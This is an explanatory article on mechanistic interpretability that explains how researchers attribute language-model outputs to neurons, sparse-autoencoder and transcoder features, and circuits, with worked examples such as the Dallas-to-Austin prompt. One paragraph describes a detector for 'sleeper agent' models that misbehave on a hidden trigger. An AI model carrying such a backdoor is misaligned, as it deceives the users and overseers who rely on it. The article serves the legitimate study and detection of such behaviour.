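# Tracing a language model's behaviour to internal features and clusters of features

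## What it means to attribute a behaviour to parts of a model

Attributing a behaviour to parts of a language model means estimating which of the numbers inside the model caused a particular output. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside a network as well as its outputs. A project starts with a behaviour, such as picking a plural verb, naming a capital city or giving dangerous medical advice. It aims to end with a short list of internal units, labels for them, and experiments showing that the behaviour changes when those units change. Software can now do most of the steps in between.

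Testing a model from the outside cannot show which computation produced an answer, because two different computations can give the same answer on one input and different answers on the next. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or on the mention of a demographic group, which only tends to accompany toxic requests. A model that responds to toxicity itself should handle unfamiliar requests much better.

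### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

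Each layer adds its results to the vector it received. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. There is one such vector for each token position, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. For layer $i$ the sum is

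$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m^{(i)}$ the output of its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). The plus signs do a lot to make attribution feasible. Since blocks only ever add, the final vector equals the original token vector plus everything that every block contributed, and an analyst can ask about each contribution separately. (A normalisation step also rescales the vectors. Analysts usually treat the scale as fixed.)

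Attention blocks move information from one token position to another. For example, a capable model continues the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model computes that continuation at the last token, "is", and only attention can bring information about "Dallas" forward to that position. Each block contains several attention heads that run in parallel. A head computes a weight for every token so far, takes a weighted mix of information from those positions, and adds it to the stream at the current position.

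An MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix, the output projection, to get back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. Some authors also use "neuron" for an entry of the block's output, after the projection, but the two kinds behave quite differently as units of analysis.

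After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities, the model emits a token, and the computation runs again with that token appended. Attribution methods mostly explain the choice of a single token. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists behaviours that unfold over many tokens among the open difficulties.

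Another tool is the gradient of the logit for "Austin" with respect to a single activation. If the activation changes by a tiny amount and the model recomputes everything downstream, the gradient is the ratio of the logit's change to the activation's change, as the activation's change shrinks towards zero. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes gradients for every activation in the model in one backward pass, so they take little compute. But because gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, they may poorly predict the effect of switching a unit off altogether, which is a big change.

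### What an explanation of "Austin" would look like

Naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas seems to take two steps, from the city to its state and from the state to its capital. But a model might instead have memorised the link between "Dallas" and "Austin", since the two names must often occur together in its training text. An explanation of the model's answer should show which process produced it. It would identify the internal units that respond to "Dallas", any that stand for Texas, and those that raise the logit for "Austin", describe which of these units drive which others, and predict how changing them would affect the answer.

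Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, produced such an account for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They found groups of units they labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Dallas units drive the Texas units, and the Texas and capital units together lead to the answer. Some shortcut reasoning also occurs alongside these two steps.

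After fixing the labels and groups, the researchers clamped each group to a negative multiple of its normal activity and reran the model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas units weakened, the "say a capital" units barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model gave continuations that were not capitals. In the most telling test, they suppressed the Texas units and switched on the California units they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce.

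The Dallas example is a success case. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they stress that even their good diagrams capture a small fraction of what the model does. But the Dallas finding holds up in a second model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and found 257 high-scoring neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups that match the earlier ones. Steering a group (scaling its activations while the model runs) changed the top answer for every group except "state". The steering results are stronger evidence than the matching groups, because a match is easier to find when researchers choose 23 neurons out of 257 by hand and Anthropic's categories are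 already published.

### From neurons to features

The Llama result is evidence against a widespread view that single neurons are poor units of explanation. People hold this view because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If a researcher finds that such a neuron influenced the word "Austin", they learn very little about why the model produced that word.

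Single entries of the residual stream are even worse units for attribution. One could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices that read from and write to it without changing the model's behaviour, so its individual coordinates are no more meaningful than other directions. Elhage and colleagues also calculate that, at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the stream carries results from about 100 times as many earlier MLP neurons as it has dimensions.

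Researchers usually explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A feature here is a direction or unit inside the model whose activation researchers treat as a single item; some authors call it a "latent". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates superposition in tiny networks trained on artificial data, for instance with five features in two dimensions. Superposition depends on the features being sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because sparse features are seldom active together and so rarely interfere. It is still an open question whether superposition accounts for polysemantic neurons in large models. Barez and colleagues note that such neurons can arise even where features do not outnumber neurons.

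If the features are directions, one can try to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $x$ is the activation (say, an MLP block's output at one token), $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, $b$ is a constant bias vector, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error term, meaning whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Training pushes for accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so most of the $f_i$ are zero on any given input. For Pythia-70M, a small open research model, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as $x$ has entries. The errors still held between 1% and 15% of the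 variance in $x$.

Including the error term makes the equation exact, so one can replace the left-hand side with the right inside the running model without changing anything, then experiment on each feature as if it were part of the model. (A transcoder does a related job for the computation of a whole MLP block; the Claude study used a version with 30 million features.) Any part of the behaviour that runs through the error term stays unexplained. SAE training also depends only on how well the sum matches $x$, not on how the model later uses $x$, so a feature can be easy to name and still have no effect on the behaviour.

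### What counts as a cause

To find out whether a unit matters, an experimenter changes it. The standard measure is the indirect effect, which comes from causal mediation analysis, a framework that interpretability researchers take largely from the work of Judea Pearl. It needs a metric $m$, a single number computed from the model's output that stands for the behaviour, and usually two inputs. For a unit with activation $a$, Marks and colleagues define it as

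$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The experimenter runs the model on $x_{\text{patch}}$ and records the unit's activation, $a_{\text{patch}}$. The experimenter then runs the model on $x_{\text{clean}}$, replaces the unit's activation with $a_{\text{patch}}$, and lets the model recompute everything downstream. The "do" denotes this replacement. The effect is "indirect" because it is the part of the input's influence on the output that passes through this one unit.

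For the Dallas prompt, the patch input could be the Oakland version, and the metric could be the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Sacramento". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the metric is 5 on the clean run and drops to 2 when one Texas feature takes its value from the Oakland run. That feature's indirect effect is then −3. Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which would give +3, so the sign convention needs checking in each paper. When there is only one input, Marks and colleagues set the unit to zero instead.

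Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every unit, which is impractical for millions of features, so researchers mostly estimate it from gradients. Testing units one by one can also be misleading, because models often contain redundant pathways. If another part takes over when a unit is switched off, a small effect does not prove that the unit was inactive. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete causal account of $n$ units would need a run for every possible subset, or $2^n$ runs. For the 23 Llama neurons above, that is more than eight million runs.

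Two other kinds of finding are easily mistaken for evidence about causes. The first is that the model represents some property, which researchers usually test by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. If a probe recovers "Texas" from the residual stream, the information is there, but the rest of the model may not use it. The second is that a feature is active on the prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports on the order of a hundred active features at each token position, yet removing nine tenths of the nodes from its graphs typically reduced the behaviour explained by only a fifth. A Texas feature might become active at every mention of Dallas and play no part in a memorised answer. Only the swap to California showed that the answer depends on it.

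Sometimes it is enough to know what a model represents. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector takes the average difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, and measures how far new activations lie along that direction. It distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. That is enough to raise an alarm, but repairing the behaviour or predicting where else it will appear requires knowing its cause.

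### From hand-found circuits to automatic pipelines

A circuit is a small set of units, with or without the connections between them, that produces a behaviour. Researchers first found circuits by hand. Vig and colleagues popularised causal scores for neurons and attention heads in 2020. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues worked out how attention heads in two-layer models combine to continue a repeated sequence, and Wang and colleagues then described a circuit of heads in GPT-2 small that picks the right name to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with ACDC, a program that tests connections one at a time and drops those that hardly affect the metric. Gradient estimates soon greatly reduced the computation needed, but the units were still mostly whole heads and MLP blocks. Marks and colleagues used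 SAE features instead in 2024, and Ameisen and colleagues followed in 2025 with attribution graphs, which trace a single prompt from its input tokens through features to the output. People still had to interpret and group the features, and in 2026 researchers began to automate that work too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, cluster and describe features automatically, while Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give the feature descriptions to a language model and ask it to form the groups. Their pipeline recovered a group for the intermediate step, the state, in 97 of 100 capitals prompts.

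The work today runs roughly in this order:

1. State the behaviour as a number, such as the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Sacramento".
2. Choose the internal units, which may be neurons, SAE features, transcoder features or whole attention heads.
3. Compute an attribution score for each unit, an estimate of its indirect effect on that number.
4. Build a circuit from the highest-scoring units and, if the question calls for it, the connections between them.
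5. Group inputs on which the model appears to use similar features, a step that comes first when nobody has a particular behaviour in mind yet.
6. Group features that play the same role into feature clusters, which many authors call supernodes.
7. Read each feature or cluster in a dashboard, a page that shows what text activates it and which outputs it promotes, and give it a label.
8. Test the labels and the circuit by switching features off, or steering them, and watching the output.

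How much an attribution needs to establish depends on its use. An auditor may only need to show that steering a cluster changes the bad answer, and Arora and colleagues went this far in *ADAG* with a case of harmful medical advice from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A developer who wants to repair a model needs labels good enough to decide what to delete. Marks and colleagues, for example, had a person read through the circuit of a classifier that guessed professions from biographies and remove the features that tracked gender. Scientists who want to know how the model computes its answers have the hardest job, because they also care about everything the circuit leaves out.

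## Turning the behaviour into a number

Every later step estimates how much an internal unit changes the metric, so the choice of metric determines which units an analyst can find. The analyst also has to choose which inputs to run and what value to replace a unit's activation with when ablating it.

### The metric

When the behaviour is a choice between two tokens, researchers mostly use the difference between their log-probabilities. To study how a model picks a verb form after "The teacher" or "The teachers", Marks and colleagues use

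$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x)$$

The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because a log-probability is a logit minus a normalising term that is the same for every token. Anything else that raises both logits equally also cancels. If both tokens are verbs, for example, this includes whatever leads the model to produce a verb. The metric is therefore good at isolating the model's choice between the two tokens, but it doesn't show what made both of them likely. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than the other common metrics, partly because logits are a nearly linear function of the residual stream, so each component adds its own amount to the difference.

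The same contribution to the logit difference can change the probability by very different amounts. Suppose there are only two possible answers and a unit adds 2 to the logit difference between them. If the difference was 0 before, the probability of the favoured answer rises from 50% to 88%. If it was 4, the probability rises from 98.2% to 99.8%, an increase about 25 times smaller. The choice of measure can therefore change where a fact seems to be stored in the model. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL with their values from another run. The last token of the subject's name mattered much more when they measured the effect by probability than by logit difference.

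The logit difference also has a weakness, because it rises both when the right answer's logit rises and when the wrong answer's logit falls. If an experiment starts from a run where the model strongly favours the wrong answer, any change that damages the model and flattens its output will look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two answers separately.

Ordinary text from a corpus often has no obvious wrong answer to compare with the right one, so Marks and colleagues use $-\log P(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the token that actually came next. This metric works on any sentence, but it doesn't distinguish between the ways a unit can lower it, which include promoting that token, promoting every token of its kind, and suppressing competing tokens. It also saturates when the token's probability is close to 1, so further support for the token barely changes the metric.

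For the capitals questions, Arora and colleagues use the sum of the model's five highest logits. This metric suits an automatic pipeline because nobody has to name an answer in advance. But on the Dallas prompt, it credits units that support the four runners-up as well as those that support "Austin". It also credits units that raise many logits together. Adding 1 to every logit would raise the metric by 5 without changing the model's probabilities.

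Bad advice runs over whole sentences, so no single token captures it. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) uses the model's loss on an entire completion, which combines $-\log P$ for all of its tokens. A feature counts as a cause if removing it would make that completion less likely. The drawback is that the loss also includes the harmless words, which make up most of a dangerous medical answer.

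All these metrics can mislead when an analyst leaves components that push against the right answer out of a circuit, because the circuit may then appear to recover more than the whole behaviour. KL divergence avoids this by comparing the model's full output distribution before and after a change. Any difference in either direction raises it, including differences among tokens that have nothing to do with the question. Accuracy is a sensible final check, but it misses the effect of a unit that moves the answer most of the way and attributes the whole change to the unit that happens to tip it over. Computing a metric takes little compute once the model has run, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at several.

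### The inputs

A matched pair is two prompts that differ in one respect, and comparing them finds the units that respond to that difference. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" finds units that process the landmark. Units that track the language can be found by comparing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" finds units that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls.

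Comparing a pair of prompts can't reveal a unit that does the same thing in both. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, the comparison misses any unit that indicates that the answer should be a country.

One pair is also weak evidence about a behaviour in general. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, without gradient estimates, and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was typically about half its mean. Researchers therefore average over many pairs, but the circuit may still depend on which pairs they collected. Méloux and colleagues resampled their datasets 100 times and searched for a circuit each time, using gradient estimates. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared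 56% of the connections that appeared in either, below the 80% they tentatively propose as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Matched pairs also need a template, and most text doesn't come from one. With single inputs, the analyst compares each activation with zero or with an average. The analyst is then looking for what contributes to the output, not only what makes it differ from another output. Arora and colleagues argue that interpretability has to work on single inputs if it is to scale, because for many interesting behaviours nobody has a good enough hypothesis to write the pairs.

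Dupre la Tour and Mossing run the same prompt repeatedly, collect completions with and without the bad behaviour, compute attribution for each kind and subtract one from the other. Because both kinds of completion answer the same prompt, the subtraction removes much of the attribution due to the topic. Averaging over many prompts then reduces the effect of chance differences in wording. The method requires prompts on which the model sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly.

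Some researchers prefer completions that the model under study wrote itself. Attribution is meant to estimate which features caused an output, and a feature can cause an output only if it is active on the prompt and able to affect the result. If a person or another model wrote the completion, nothing inside this model caused it. One can still compute the gradients, but they describe what would make the model more likely to write that text. That may help with steering, but it doesn't explain how the model came to misbehave.

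### What replaces an ablated unit

Ablation means replacing a unit's activation, and the choice of replacement determines what the experiment tests. In the earlier sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 small fills in "Mary" as the person John gave a drink to, a task called indirect object identification.

- **Zero** removes everything the unit contributed. A unit that makes the model output a name, whichever name it is, will matter.
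- **The average** over similar prompts with other names keeps what those prompts have in common, including the fact that a name comes next. What remains to explain is the choice of name.
- **The value from a paired prompt** removes only what differs between the two prompts. If the second prompt has Mary giving the drink, the test finds units that carry who the recipient is. If it has three different names, the test also catches units that detect that a name occurs twice.

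Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that one cannot define the best circuit for a set of prompts without specifying the ablation. They show this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods that used values from other inputs, but had judged them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score connections directly, then judged all three against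 the circuit that matched the methods' own ablation, and all three scored perfectly.

Zero is also an arbitrary value for many neurons, and setting a lot of them to zero can put the model in a state it never normally reaches. This matters less for SAE features, which are zero on most inputs anyway. An average depends on the prompts used to compute it. Marks and colleagues average over prompts from the same task, while Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over a wide range of prompts, so replacing an activation with their average also removes information about the task.

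The choice of replacement value in an ablation sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies models that are given sums whose answers are all one too high and learn to continue the pattern. Ablating a set of attention heads reduced accuracy on the shifted sums to 0% and restored accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zero, an average or a value specific to each prompt.

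### Faithfulness and completeness

With a metric, a dataset and a baseline, an analyst can score a circuit. Let $m(M)$ be the metric's average for the full model, $m(C)$ its average when everything outside circuit $C$ is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ its average when every unit is ablated. Marks and colleagues define

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the average logit difference is 4 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model, and 3.3 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ avoids crediting the circuit with what the model can do when every unit is set to its average. The model can still do part of the task in that state because the averages contain information about the task, though none about the particular input.

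Completeness is the same ratio for the circuit's complement, meaning all the units outside it:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If ablating the circuit leaves a logit difference of 1.2, completeness is 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2. A low score is good here because little of the behaviour survives without the circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces an older, stricter definition to Wang and colleagues. That definition requires the circuit and the full model to stay close to each other after the analyst removes any subset of the circuit from both. There are far too many subsets to try, and a small sample may be unreliable.

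Neither ratio has to fall between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues reported that their name-picking circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues rescored the same circuit and got results from below 0% to above 100%, depending on whether they ablated heads or connections, which replacement values they used, and whether they treated token positions separately. The result also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing. If the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit scores 2 and 1, with a baseline of zero, then dividing the averages gives 67%, while averaging the two percentages gives 125%.

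Completeness can also be negative. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that ablating all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of the name-picking circuit lowered it by 4.75. The formula above gives a completeness of about −0.29. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact but lower it when the circuit is ablated.

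A score may also describe a larger circuit than the one the search found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of testing a circuit made of connections. The first keeps only the selected connections, and the second keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has a selected one. The second raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

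### Redundant features

Suppose a metric equals the larger of two feature activations, $m = \max(a, b)$, with $a = 4$ and $b = 3$. Ablating a feature sets its activation to zero.

| Features ablated | Metric | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0 |
| A | 3 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | −4 |

Ablating B alone has no effect, although B preserves three quarters of the behaviour when A is ablated. If both activations were 4, ablating either feature alone would have no effect. Faithfulness doesn't reveal the problem, because a circuit containing only A gets a perfect score of 1. Completeness does, because ablating that circuit leaves 3 of the original 4, a score of 0.75 where 0 is ideal. Adding B to the circuit lowers the score to 0. Chen and colleagues point out that the smallest faithful circuit needs only one of several interchangeable branches, while a complete circuit needs them all.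 A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore tend to leave out the other branches.

One remedy is to start with both features ablated and restore them one at a time. Restoring A gives 4 and restoring B gives 3, so this method detects both. But it fails when the behaviour requires both features. If the metric were the smaller of the two activations, restoring either one alone would give 0, whereas ablating either one would show the full effect.

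Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small. The name-picking circuit has "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues restored one of them on its own, the logit difference rose by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Ablating the same head in the intact model lowered it by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect. Heads that detect the repeated name show the reverse pattern. Restoring one alone has an effect near zero, because its output only matters if other heads are working. The rankings from restoring and ablating heads agree almost perfectly when the paired prompts are very similar, as in the verb-form task, but using similar pairs can also miss heads that the circuit needs.

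Chen and colleagues propose running the search in both directions and comparing the results. Connections that appear only under restoration may be redundant, and those that appear only under ablation probably depend on a partner. Finding out which units back each other up takes more work. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied four backup heads in the name-picking circuit and found that ablating the whole group of name movers made almost no difference to the effect of three of them. One would expect these heads to matter more once the name movers are gone, because they behave much like name movers.

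## Choosing the internal units to attribute to

The backup-head experiments treated each attention head of GPT-2 small as one unit. An analyst can instead score single MLP neurons, or features that a separate network has learned from the activations. Heads and neurons are already part of the model. Learned features are usually easier to label, but someone has to train the network that finds them, and that network only approximates the model.

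### Whole heads and raw neurons

A small model has few enough attention heads that a researcher can ablate each one in turn instead of estimating its effect from gradients, and nothing needs training. But a head's output is a vector that mixes everything the head moved, and the same head may do unrelated jobs on different texts. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, name heads after what they do on the prompt under study and don't expect the names to hold elsewhere. Several heads may also share one job, so no single head explains it. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built an interactive tool for examining individual heads.

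Before an MLP's output projection, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so each neuron has its own behaviour. After the projection, each output is a weighted sum of all the neurons. Marks and colleagues found that SAE features performed much better than these projected outputs. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons before the projection, in Llama 3.1 8B, and needed circuits only about a hundredth the size of those built from projected outputs, which removed much of the SAEs' advantage.

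Raw neurons have no error term, because together they determine the block's output exactly. An analyst can also follow them through a model's training without fitting a new dictionary (a set of learned features) at each stage. Neurons may be hard to label, though, and when Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a threshold to zero, transcoders did substantially better than the remaining neurons on all their measures.

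Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the strongest neurons approximate whole MLP blocks on general text, and how readable those neurons are. Arora and colleagues tested how few neurons control the choice of a verb form when all others are held at their averages, and they compared neurons with SAEs, not transcoders. A few neurons can control a verb form even if fully describing the block takes many more.

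### SAE features at three sites

An SAE computes its feature activations from an activation vector $x$ with one matrix and a nonlinear function $g$:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The function $g$ is meant to make most activations zero. ReLU sets negative values to zero, JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values.

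Marks and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of each layer in Pythia-70M. Each activation vector has 512 entries, and each SAE has 32,768 features. Features on the residual stream can represent anything that earlier layers have written. Features on an attention or MLP output cover only what that block adds, which makes it easier to tell where information entered the stream.

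The site also determines how much deleting the error terms damages the model. Marks and colleagues found that deleting the errors on the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how much of its performance any circuit could recover. Deleting the errors on attention and MLP outputs did less harm. This is expected, because everything later layers receive passes through the stream, while an error in one block's output affects only that block's contribution.

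SAEs trained on attention outputs tend to have many dead features, which never activate. In 2025 the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University traced most of these to the fact that the outputs occupy only a small part of the available dimensions, according to the notes for its software library, *Language-Model-SAEs* (2024). The team proposed initializing the features inside that part.

According to Marks and colleagues, the main obstacle to using SAE features on larger models is training the SAEs, since each layer needs up to three. SAEs also show what the model represents at a given point but reveal little about how it computed that representation. For example, one SAE may find a "Dallas" feature before an MLP block, and another may find a "Texas" feature after it. Because the block is nonlinear, how much "Dallas" contributes to "Texas" depends on what else is active.

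### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts its output. If $h_\ell$ is the input at layer $\ell$, it computes

$$z_\ell = \sigma\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}} h_\ell + b^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat m_\ell = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}} z_\ell + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}$$

where $z_\ell$ holds the feature activations and $\hat m_\ell$ is the prediction. This has the same form as a simple MLP block, but with far more units, few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from the residual stream along one fixed direction and writes along another. How strongly one feature feeds a later one through the stream is therefore a fixed number, the dot product of the first feature's writing direction and the second's reading direction. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders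 on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

With a separate transcoder for each layer, similar features tend to appear in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids such chains by letting a feature write to its own layer and all later ones:

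$$\hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell \to \ell'}_{\text{dec}} z_\ell + b^{\ell'}_{\text{dec}}$$

The CLT reduced the Copenhagen chain to features in layer 1, and the average path from input to output in that graph fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may be less accurate. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the CLT graph omits it.

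Each CLT feature needs a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. In a 16-layer model that is 16 vectors for a feature in the first layer and one for a feature in the last, or 8.5 on average. Ameisen and colleagues estimate these training costs on H100s, a type of data-centre chip:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
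| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

On a machine with eight H100s, the larger run would take about 20 days. Ameisen and colleagues still found that CLTs matched or outperformed per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because CLTs reach a given quality with fewer features. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for training CLTs and fitted about a million features to Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the storage needed for the recorded activations of 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

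Even a large CLT has substantial reconstruction error. Anthropic's largest, with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had a normalised error of 21.7% with about 235 features active per token. A CLT with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model had an error of 11.5%. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", so some of the compute used to train a CLT may go to relearning what the model already had.

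### Building a replacement model

Replacing every MLP output with a transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model, whose MLP computations consist entirely of features. Small errors in early layers change the input to later layers, so the errors build up. Ameisen and colleagues ran their 18-layer model this way, with its attention layers working as usual, and the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on about half the prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence.

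An account of a model that gives a different answer half the time is of limited use. To study a single prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its MLP outputs, its attention weights and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream.
2. Replace each MLP block with the transcoder's prediction, and add an error term equal to whatever the prediction missed.
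3. Hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their recorded values.

The result matches the original exactly, but only on that prompt, because the error terms are computed for it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. The match is not evidence that the features are good. A transcoder that always predicted zero would match too, because the error terms would make up the entire difference.

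Two scores measure how much of the computation the features account for. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens through features alone. Graph completeness, which gives partial credit, is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. (It is different from the completeness defined earlier, for which 0 is ideal.) On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got a replacement score of 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, although graph completeness was almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. Long paths help explain the gap in replacement scores. If errors supply a tenth of the input at every step, 81% of the influence remains after two steps, but only 66% after four.

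Replacement scores are comparable only if the dictionaries use similar numbers of active features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested four designs on 100 prompts. One version had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, probably because it used 452 features per token where others used 360. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* treats the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction only, and prefers to judge dictionaries by how closely the full replacement model's output matches the original's. A good replacement should account for the behaviour on its own and react to changes as the original does.

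The local replacement model and the original model react differently to the same changes in activations. When Ameisen and colleagues compared them, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and the effects diverged much more in size than in direction.

### Why analysts freeze attention, and what that hides

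Holding attention fixed makes the arithmetic of a graph work. At position $t$, an attention head adds

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_{OV}\, r_s$$

to the residual stream, where $r_s$ is the (rescaled) stream at position $s$, $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies, and $A_{ts}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$. The head computes these weights from the stream too, by comparing a query vector from position $t$ with a key vector from each earlier position. A change at one position can therefore alter both what the head moves and how much attention every other position gets. With $A_{ts}$ held constant, the output is a plain weighted sum. An analyst can then split a feature's input, before its threshold, into one contribution from each earlier feature, token and error term, and the contributions add up exactly.

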